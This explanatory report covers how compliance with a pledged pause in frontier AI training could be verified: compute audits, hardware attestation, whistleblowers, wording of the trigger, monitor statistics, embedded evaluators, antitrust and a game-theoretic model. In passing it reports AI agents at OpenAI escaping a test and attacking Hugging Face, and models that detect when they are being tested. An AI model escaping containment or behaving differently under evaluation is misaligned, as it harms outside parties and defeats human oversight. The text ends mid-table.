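Some pledges would allow training below a limit, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A typical proposal is 10^25 FLOP. To check such a limit, monitors have to do something like an audit of the cluster's time:

1. The operator declares each job, including the code, the data, the chip-hours and copies of the model saved along the way.
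2. Monitors pick stretches of training at random and re-run them, to see whether they get from one saved copy to approximately the next.
3. They work out how much chip time the declared jobs needed.
4. They compare this with the time that the cluster had available and with its power use.

The rival passes if the unaccounted-for time is too short for a forbidden run. On a large cluster, this test requires precise accounting. If monitors can account for 95% of the time of a cluster with 100,000 chips, the other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic for an Nvidia H100, together they would exceed 10^25 operations in about two months.

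To re-run a rival's training, a monitor also needs the rival's model weights, code and data, which are the most valuable things an AI company owns. Baker and colleagues propose using a small computing cluster that both sides can secure. The monitor would supply and operate the machines, and the rival would control what leaves the building, so that little more than a pass or fail result gets out. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to arrange. Monitors would also need tests to catch a rival that submits convincing records of training that never happened.

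Monitors could use network taps to record samples of the data that chips exchange. But tapping every connection would require redesigning proprietary hardware, and taps further from the chips miss much of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the rival also has to give the monitors a key.

In principle, the chips could keep these accounts themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for every model, stating what code and data produced it. Related features are already on the market, and the UK AI Security Institute used some in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology, and engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself once the chip has left the factory.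 Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

An alternative is to attach a separate secure processor to each chip. The processor could, for example, take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

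### Undeclared clusters

Power meters and audits work only at sites that monitors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, because a state could use them to run both experiments and AI systems that do the research.

One way to find hidden data centres is to look for missing chips and money, such as chips that have left their registered location or spending that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. Suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment could also disclose who has been buying it. When the evidence points to a particular site, inspectors have to visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever done so, which suggests that a legal right to inspect may be of little use if governments are reluctant to invoke it.

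Large training runs are getting harder to find as developers learn to spread them over many sites. Several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so monitors may have to track fairly small clusters.

Monitors can also rely on insiders. In the programme Baker and colleagues outline, employees could confidentially check some of their employer's declarations, meet the monitors regularly in person and report violations anonymously. Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families, and financial rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews would not depend on anyone volunteering. Monitors would ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions, to protect unrelated secrets, and look for contradictions in the answers.

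Such programmes have many potential sources in a large project. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project within a year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%.

These chances aren't independent in practice, because a government can vet and watch the whole team. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, despite its large workforce. AI projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Personnel-based methods seem much more promising against a company in a country with a free press than against a secret state project.

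### Algorithmic research, distillation and small experiments

A ban on frontier research would have to cover experiments that need very little equipment. Scher cites a study of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the innovations behind them. Those chips would cost less than $240,000, at $30,000 each. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size worldwide.

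Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which ones are worth keeping. Monitors are more likely to know about a big cluster than a small one, and inspectors could review the code of all training there for methods that nobody knew before the ban. This would prevent a rival from using its secret discoveries on declared clusters, but not on hidden ones.

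Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that declare themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, encourage compliance without verifying it. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of code and of the tasks people give AI models.

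The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies similarly. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a modest step towards this, although their task is not to look for banned research. Automated code review could be less intrusive, since the software could report possible violations without showing the code to a human inspector. Monitors would need to be confident that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had fooled the software.

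Other mechanisms on the list would be hard to accept in a free society. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices where personal phones are forbidden, and polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, also makes monitoring harder. It can save developers a lot of work, and to someone watching power use it would probably look like ordinary inference on the stronger model, followed by a training run that might be quite small. Inspectors could check training data for machine-written text, or an agreement could limit which models may generate training data, but methods for proving what data went into a model need more research. A company that pauses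 training while it sells access to its best model may also be supplying training data to a rival that hasn't paused.

Monitors can test a rival's models for improvements that the declared work doesn't explain. This is useful when monitors have little other access, but a secret project needn't submit its models for testing, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A sudden jump in scores would justify asking the rival questions, but little else.

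Even a poorly monitored ban would discourage many people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level if governments made it illegal, though he calls this figure speculative. Effort would presumably fall much less in a country whose government was running a secret project.

### How soon the missing tools could be ready

Scher and Thiergart expected most of their mechanisms to need years of research, but thought that inspections could begin immediately and that restricted connections needed only minor changes to existing equipment. They also noted strong precedents for whistleblower programmes and interviews. In November 2024 they estimated that the add-on processor would take under two years once work began. In June 2026 Scher still thought that checking how chips are used needed significant research. He considered whistleblowing,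 interviews, intelligence and signed statements from staff straightforward to introduce, but did not estimate how long the other mechanisms would take to build.

Experiments in 2026 suggest that monitors can classify a single chip's activity from power readings, at least against disguises that the researchers thought of themselves. Scher and Thiergart had expected classifying a state's chip activity this way to be difficult. We would learn much more from a trial on a real cluster in which the operator is free to cheat and the monitors don't know when it will.

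Monitors lack some evidence because they don't have permission to collect it. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so a rival that opens its data centres could provide a good deal of evidence now. The table shows what this means for three promises a pledge might contain.

| Promise | What monitors can confirm now without the rival's help | What they could confirm with its cooperation | What they cannot yet confirm |
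|---|---|---|---|
| No new large cluster | No large new data centre is visible in satellite and infrared images | Registered chips are where they should be, and inspected buildings have no hidden halls | Nobody has built a hidden or scattered cluster from unregistered chips |
| No training above a computation limit | A known site is too small to exceed the limit in a given time, if its power supply is small enough | Restricted connections keep chips in inspected clusters from joining a large run; power sensors may help once they work on real clusters | The exact computation used by a state that is determined to cheat, or any training in undeclared clusters |
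| No frontier research | Very little: published papers and new products may reveal open violations | Declared organisations show no sign of banned work in audits, code reviews and interviews | Nobody is running small experiments, distilling models in secret or using AI systems to do the research |

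## Wording a compliance condition that can be met

Two honest people could agree on every fact about a rival's conduct and still disagree about whether it had "verifiably stopped". In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and slowed other work, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. A competitor that had promised to pause "if our rivals verifiably stop" could have argued either that OpenAI had stopped or that it had only interrupted one kind of training.

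The phrase leaves six questions open. The answers in the right-hand column are examples, and a drafter could reasonably choose other numbers.

| Question | Loose wording | Wording an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which actors? | "Our rivals" | The companies listed in an annex, their subsidiaries, and anyone who trains models for them |
| Which activity? | "Stop" | All training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model); serving users may continue |
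| Which limit? | None | No new model with more than 10^25 operations behind it, counting those spent on any model it started from |
| Over what period? | None | Every day from a stated start date, with a report each month |
| On whose finding? | "Verifiably" | A majority of a named panel, on which nobody votes on their own case |
| What if evidence is missing or disputed? | None | Stated deadlines, and a stated result when they pass |

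The list of actors is the hardest part of the condition to get right. If it covers only American companies, the pause can begin while Chinese ones carry on, but if it covers every developer in the world, any one of them can block the pause. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that Anthropic's own discussion of a verified pause never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without China. A sensible list would include the developers with enough chips to overtake the pausing company during the pause, and would have a rule for adding others.

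The limit has to count earlier training. Otherwise, a rival could stop training just below the limit, save the model, rename it and continue. The period also has to be continuous, or a rival could stop for the inspection and start again afterwards.

Missing evidence needs two rules. If gaps count as compliance, a rival gains by hiding things, but if they count as violations, a broken meter can end a pause that everybody is keeping. It therefore makes sense to treat a refusal differently from a fault. With these choices, the condition might read:

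> We will train no model above the limit as long as the panel finds, each month, that no company in the annex has trained one since the start date. A company that refuses the panel access for 14 days is in breach. If equipment fails, the panel has 30 days to obtain other evidence. If a company disputes a finding, our pause continues for up to 45 days while the panel decides.

An outsider could apply this text. But if every company in the annex adopted it, none of them would ever pause.

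### The circular wait

A joint signature avoids the deadlock that occurs when each company waits for the other's verified compliance, because nobody can observe compliance with a pause until the pause has begun. If company A must stop once the panel finds that company B has stopped, and B has made the same promise about A, neither will stop. The panel will correctly report this every month, and both companies will have kept their word.

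The fault is in the trigger. Better monitoring can't fix it, since the panel in the example already makes no mistakes, but there are at least three ways to repair the trigger itself.

A pledge can set a common start date instead of making each company's pause depend on its rivals' conduct. For example, each company promises to stop on 1 March if the others have signed the same promise by then. This is easy to draft, but the pause still depends on signatures, and each company relies on the others' word until the first monitoring report. It also gives every company a reason to rush large training runs through in February.

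Under a readiness condition, the pause begins once monitors have installed their equipment and checked each company's baseline declaration of its chips and data centres. Rivals can meet this condition while they are still training, so nobody has to stop first. Monitors can also practise on real training before the pause, whereas the panel would have to stage its tests once everybody had stopped. The panel can measure how much of that training the meters detect and invite each operator to try to hide some.

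Readiness means the panel could catch a company cheating, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop training, so the condition still needs a start date, such as 30 days after the panel certifies the last company. A rival that prefers to keep training can delay the installation for years. The pledge can't prevent that, but it can set a deadline after which the panel publishes who is ready and who is not.

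The remaining option is to start on signatures and continue only on verified compliance. Once all the companies have signed, they stop for, say, 90 days, and the pause lapses unless the panel has found by then that they are complying. A company that cheats can then do no more damage than roughly 90 days of secret training allows, plus the time the others need to restart. It also gives companies that want the pause to last a reason to let monitors in quickly. However, 90 days may be too short to set up useful monitoring, in which case honest companies will restart too, and they may find it harder to agree a second time.

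For closely matched developers, a readiness condition with a start date looks safest, because none of them has to stop before it can check whether the others have stopped. Starting on signatures is more attractive when a developer can tolerate losing three months, or when the promise is easy to keep for a short time, such as not beginning a new data centre. Under either option, the monthly finding in the draft above determines whether the pause continues, but no longer whether it starts.

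### How much a clean report proves

The panel also needs a standard of proof. How much it can conclude from a clean report depends on what it believed beforehand and on how often the monitoring catches violations.

Suppose the panel is 80% sure that a rival is complying. Its monitor catches 60% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of those who comply. Out of 1,000 rivals like this one, 800 would comply, and 784 of those would get a clean report. Of the 200 violators, 80 would also get one. So 784 of the 864 clean reports would be correct, and a clean report raises the panel's belief in compliance from 80% to about 91%.

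If the monitor catches only 10% of violators, 180 of the 200 get a clean report. A clean report then barely raises the panel's belief, to about 81%.

In general, if *p* is the prior belief in compliance, *f* the false-alarm rate and *d* the detection probability, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a clean report as

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

| Detection probability | Belief in compliance after a clean report, starting from 80% | The same, starting from 50% | Belief in a violation after an alarm, starting from 80% belief in compliance |
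|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 52% | 56% |
| 60% | 91% | 71% | 88% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% | 92% |

It would be better to require that a monitor has caught at least, say, 80% of staged violations and now reports none than to require "95% confidence" that the rivals have stopped. To reach 95%, someone who is already 80% confident would need a monitor that catches about 79% of violations, while someone who is 50% confident would need one that catches about 95%. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to start from the same figure, and neither can prove the other's wrong, but they can test a monitor together.

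If each month gave an independent 10% chance of catching a violator, twelve clean reports in a row would raise the panel's confidence that a rival is complying from 80% to about 92%. But a rival that has found a blind spot, such as a data centre nobody knows about, will pass every month for the same reason, so later reports add very little to the first.

False alarms add up too. Four complying rivals, each checked monthly, face 48 checks a year. At a 2% false-alarm rate, and treating the checks as independent, the chance of getting through the year without a false alarm is 0.98^48, or about 38%. There is therefore about a 62% chance of at least one. A pledge that lapses on any alarm would probably end within a year even if everybody kept it. (Shared faults, such as a bug in every meter, would make the alarms arrive in clusters, so the true figure could be lower.)

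The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per check to bring the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. An easier solution is to have an alarm trigger an inspection, and to end the pause only if the inspectors find a violation. If inspectors also wrongly accuse 2% of complying rivals, and their mistakes are independent of the monitor's, the chance of a false finding in a year falls to about 2%. However, inspectors will miss some real violations. If they confirm 80% of those the monitor catches, overall detection drops from 60% to 48%.

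### Who decides whether a rival has complied

A government could rely on its own intelligence agencies, which can monitor a rival without its permission. But the agencies can rarely publish how they know something, and a government that wants to restart training has a reason to find a violation. A company has no intelligence agency, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether its competitors have met its conditions.

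The parties to a joint commission judge each other. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, to deal with disputes about their missile treaties. It met in private, which let both sides explain suspicious activity without embarrassment, but it had no way to settle a real disagreement. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet Union didn't admit the breach until 1989. A commission for an AI pause would need a neutral member with a casting vote, or a rule for what happens when its members are split.

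An international body can employ its own inspectors, and its findings have more authority with countries outside the dispute, but it can be slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment plant in August 2002, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Three years is a very long lead in AI. Anthropic warned, in a passage Goldstein quotes, that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust".

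### How far embedded evaluators have got

Embedded evaluators are the only candidates who have started work inside frontier developers. When Amodei promised them employee-like access to Anthropic, Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic has gone further so far. It began embedded evaluation with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic funds this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

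In October Anthropic let a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

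These terms followed an argument over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over this, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

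- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's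 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four teams will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

To verify a pause, evaluators would have to determine whether a company has trained a model above a limit. That is a narrower question than how a model will behave in the real world, which test results often fail to predict, according to researchers who spoke to NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators who can read the schedule of every cluster should be able to answer the narrower question fairly well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing power and training as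 too commercially sensitive to publish, but an evaluator could examine it and publish only a yes or no, which would give away few secrets.

None of the announced assignments includes this check, and no evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can look for secret training in China.

Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. An evaluator who had to announce that a company broke a pause would face much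 more pressure.

A pledge could reduce this pressure by having the embedded teams collect evidence for the panel to judge. The panel would choose the teams and pay them from a common fund, and a company could reject a team member only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest. Using a separate team at each company would also comply with a ban on working inside two laboratories at once, one of the protections that Reuters says the companies and evaluators were discussing.

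### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes all of this risky for companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

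The risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own decision, under public pressure, faces little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal agreement to pause carries the most. An intermediate option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and tell the companies when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

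Good drafting therefore makes the legal problem worse. A list of rivals, a numerical limit, monthly reports and a penalty for cheating all make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A conditional pledge published by one company looks like a unilateral statement, but if three competitors publish matching pledges, a court might well infer an agreement.

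Good intentions may not protect a company from antitrust liability. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

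Exchanging evidence creates a separate antitrust problem, because competitors aren't supposed to share information such as chip counts and training schedules. In 2014 the federal authorities gave some reassurance to companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this doesn't necessarily extend to coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies could send the raw evidence only to the panel, which would tell them nothing except its finding. That should help with the exchange of secrets, but not with the antitrust risk of the agreement to stop.

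The companies and the authorities disagree about whether anyone needs an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also argued that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. They may all be right about safety discussions, but an agreement to stop development is a different matter. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October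 AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a given threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He doesn't expect one soon. In the meantime, a group of companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review of its planned pause, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits, but it is specific enough for the readiness condition to list alongside the meters and declarations. A pledge that is merely "subject to applicable law" gives the company a second way to avoid pausing.

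### When a verifiability condition is an excuse

A company that promises to pause once it can verify its rivals' compliance gives up nothing until then. It can be praised for its restraint, and perhaps weaken the case for regulation, while training at full speed.

Anthropic attracted some of this suspicion in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing a week earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up hype. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed to the timing. The timing is weak evidence about motives, since a company about to go public can still be sincere. But the objection applies whatever the motives, because a pledge has no effect on training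 if nobody can satisfy its condition.

Anthropic replies that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wants. In February, when it dropped its pause commitment, it had already argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. This argument has some merit. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause and gathered tens of thousands of signatures. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused. A company that had paused alone would probably have lost ground for little benefit.

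However, every developer can give the same reply, and each may believe that it is the careful one. The reply also justifies only attaching a condition, not leaving that condition impossible to satisfy when the author can do parts of the work itself.

A sceptic can ask what a company would do differently if it thought the pause might really happen. Some preparations would be a waste of money for a company that never expected to stop:

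- opening its own data centres to meters and inspectors first, without waiting for its rivals to do the same;
- letting researchers try to hide training on one of its real clusters, and publishing how often the monitors caught them;
- paying for monitoring research that it doesn't control;
- asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan;
- agreeing in advance to accept the panel's findings against itself.

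None of these requires the company to pause, so none would give a competitor the lead. They make a pledge more believable but don't guarantee it, because they cost far less than a pause and a rich company could pay for them all and still back out.

By this standard, Anthropic's pledge is better than an empty one but unfinished. METR's access is an example of opening up first, although for a different purpose. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity, but the work they describe is testing models and safeguards, which won't show whether a rival's data centre has stopped training. Anthropic has also written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but its June statement specified none of these. It could publish all three without new technology, along with a date for reporting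 what it has done to make the condition achievable.

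## Calculating when a signature is enough

Until monitoring works, a country or company that wants a joint pause can either pause as soon as its rivals sign or keep training until it can verify their compliance. The first option risks a false start, in which a rival keeps training, and the second risks a missed pause, in which rivals who would have kept their word never stop. The better option depends on how likely the rivals are to comply and how much harm each mistake would do. Nobody knows these numbers, but a simple calculation with rough estimates shows which of them matter most.

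The numbers below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University about a pause between two rival countries. Gan values survival at 1 for each country and sole control of advanced AI at a further 4. The countries share that control equally if both pause or both train stronger models. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither trains, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Training lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

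| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It trains in secret while its rival pauses | (1 − 0.2) × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | (1 − 0.1) × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | (1 − 0.4) × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival trains | (1 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race, but each would do even better by cheating. (Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

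### Acting on signatures or waiting for verification

Gan doesn't compare signatures with verification, so the next three results are separate arithmetic on his payoffs and not findings from his paper.

Suppose a country thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*. Pausing once the rival signs is then worth 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) on average. A race is worth 1.0, so pausing is better if *p* is more than 0.4/1.9, or about 21%. A country could think its rival almost four times as likely to cheat as to comply and still do better by pausing. The threshold is low because a country gains 1.5 over a race if both sides pause and loses only 0.4 if its rival cheats.

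The threshold depends mostly on that loss of 0.4. In Gan's example, a deceived country loses its share of control but otherwise lives on as before. Someone who expects a hostile power with sole control of advanced AI to behave badly would choose a much lower payoff than 0.6. A payoff of −1 raises the threshold to 2/3.5, or 57%. Two officials could therefore agree about a rival's honesty and still disagree about whether to accept its signature, because one thinks being deceived would be a setback and the other a disaster.

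(The comparison supposes that a country that declines to pause ends up in a race. If its rival would pause anyway, a selfish country would do best to keep training and collect 3.2.)

Second, the chance of compliance depends on the rival's payoffs. If nobody can monitor the rival, it gets 3.2 by cheating on a country that has paused and 2.5 by complying. If the other country is secretly racing, the rival gets 1.0 by training and 0.6 by complying. A rival that cares only about these payoffs will therefore always cheat, so the chance of compliance can't reach the 21% threshold.

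Real governments and companies may also fear a leak or a scandal, or dislike breaking their word. These concerns change the rival's decision only if they are worth at least 0.7 to it, the difference between 3.2 and 2.5. Whether a signature is enough therefore depends on how likely the rival is to put that much weight on keeping it. The Soviet leadership evidently put too little weight on keeping to the Biological Weapons Convention.

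Third, a country can wait for verification. In Gan's example, a verified pause is worth 1.638 to each country (2.5 from pausing minus 0.862 for monitoring). If verification arrives with probability *q*, and the race continues otherwise, waiting is worth 1.638*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*). At a 50% chance of compliance, pausing on signatures is worth 1.55, so waiting is better only if verification is at least 86% likely to arrive. At a 30% chance of compliance, pausing on signatures is worth 1.17, and the threshold falls to 27%.

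| Chance that the rival complies | How likely verification must be for waiting to be better, if a deceived country gets 0.6 | The same, if a deceived country gets −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | Waiting is always better |
| 50% | 86% | Waiting is always better |
| 60% | Waiting is never better | 16% |
| 70% | Waiting is never better | 71% |
| 80% | Waiting is never better | Waiting is never better |

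Waiting can be worse even when verification is certain to arrive, because Gan's monitoring is expensive. Once a country is more than about 55% sure of its rival (or 75%, in the right-hand column), the monitoring costs more than the remaining risk of deception. If monitoring were free, the 86% would fall to 37%.

These figures ignore any losses during the wait, when both countries are still racing. A loss of 0.1 would make signatures the better choice at a 50% chance of compliance, even if verification were certain, and would raise the figure at a 30% chance from 27% to 42%. The wait could be long. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), verifying rules on AI in data centres seems possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In the scenario Gan uses, AI developed at full speed goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human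 scientists in every field in 18 months. So *q* should be the chance that verification arrives while a pause would still be useful, which may be much lower than the chance that it ever arrives.

### The detection probability that deters cheating

Monitoring gives the rival a reason to comply that doesn't depend on its conscience. Suppose the rival trains in secret and the monitors catch it in time with probability *d*. Gan assumes that the other country then restarts, which returns both to a race worth 1.0. If the monitors miss it, the rival gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth

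1.0*d* + 3.2(1 − *d*) = 3.2 − 2.2*d*.

Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile when *d*, the chance of detection, reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Monitors who miss two violations out of three can still deter cheating, because a rival that gets caught loses the whole benefit of the pause.

A chance of detection high enough to deter a rival doesn't guarantee catching it. At 32%, a rival that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. It might cheat because it values control more than Gan supposes, or because it thinks it has found a blind spot.

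The 32% also doesn't depend on how much the deceived country suffers. Whether that country gets a payoff of 0.6 or −1, the rival faces the same gamble, so the same monitoring deters it from cheating. A country that would find deception disastrous may well want more protection, and should set a separate limit on the chance that cheating succeeds.

Gan assumes that monitors who are watching a cheat have the same chance of discovering it each month. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). The response window is the time a pausing country has to detect secret training and restart before its rival's gain becomes decisive. If it is 12 months, monitors need to average 0.0319 discoveries a month for a 32% chance of detection. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to catch a cheat.

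Each country pays 27 times this rate for monitoring, which gives the 0.862. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so the highest rate they can both accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. At that rate, the chance of catching a cheat within 12 months would be only 49%. A 90% chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by pausing. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% before both countries would accept that.

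The same two limits determine the shortest response window that an agreement can survive:

- the rate that deters cheating is ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or 0.383/*w*;
- the rate that both countries will pay for is at most 0.0556;
- the first is no higher than the second only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

Gan's "critical window" is the minimum time a country must have to catch a cheat and respond for monitoring to be worth paying for. With less time, monitoring could still deter cheating in principle, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

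Suppose, though, that a country does enough monitoring that it should deter the rival, but the rival cheats anyway. The country gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it doesn't, which averages 0.73. Subtracting 0.86 for the monitoring leaves −0.13. The country would need to be about 64% sure of compliance for a monitored pause to beat a race, compared with 21% for an unmonitored one. At Gan's figure for monitoring, it is worth doing because it makes the rival more likely to comply, but it is a poor way to limit the damage from a rival that nothing deters.

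Another way to deter cheating is to make it less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* argues that an agreement is more stable if verification keeps a defector from building a large lead. In Gan's example, cutting the payoff from undetected cheating from 3.2 to 2.8 would lower the required detection probability from 32% to 17%. Slow connections between groups of chips might reduce the payoff by limiting the size of a secret run, even if nobody notices it.

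### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, the response window starts at 12 months because a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, through what Gan calls diffusion. As it closes the gap, it has less left to learn from the leader and relies increasingly on its own slower research.

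During the pause, both countries stop research that makes their models more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan lets them keep adding chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only every year. A secret project that starts in month 12 works from the same models as one that starts on the first day, but it has twice the research capacity, so it takes less time to overtake the paused leader.

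| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing, because monitoring strong enough to deter cheating has become too expensive. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the leader's lead has not shrunk.

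A time limit for detecting violations that seems short enough at the start can therefore be too long later. Monitors who need ten months to detect a secret project would find it in time if it started on the first day, but if it started in month 12, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

Gan changes several of the assumptions to see how far the date moves.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can support the pause |
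|---|---|
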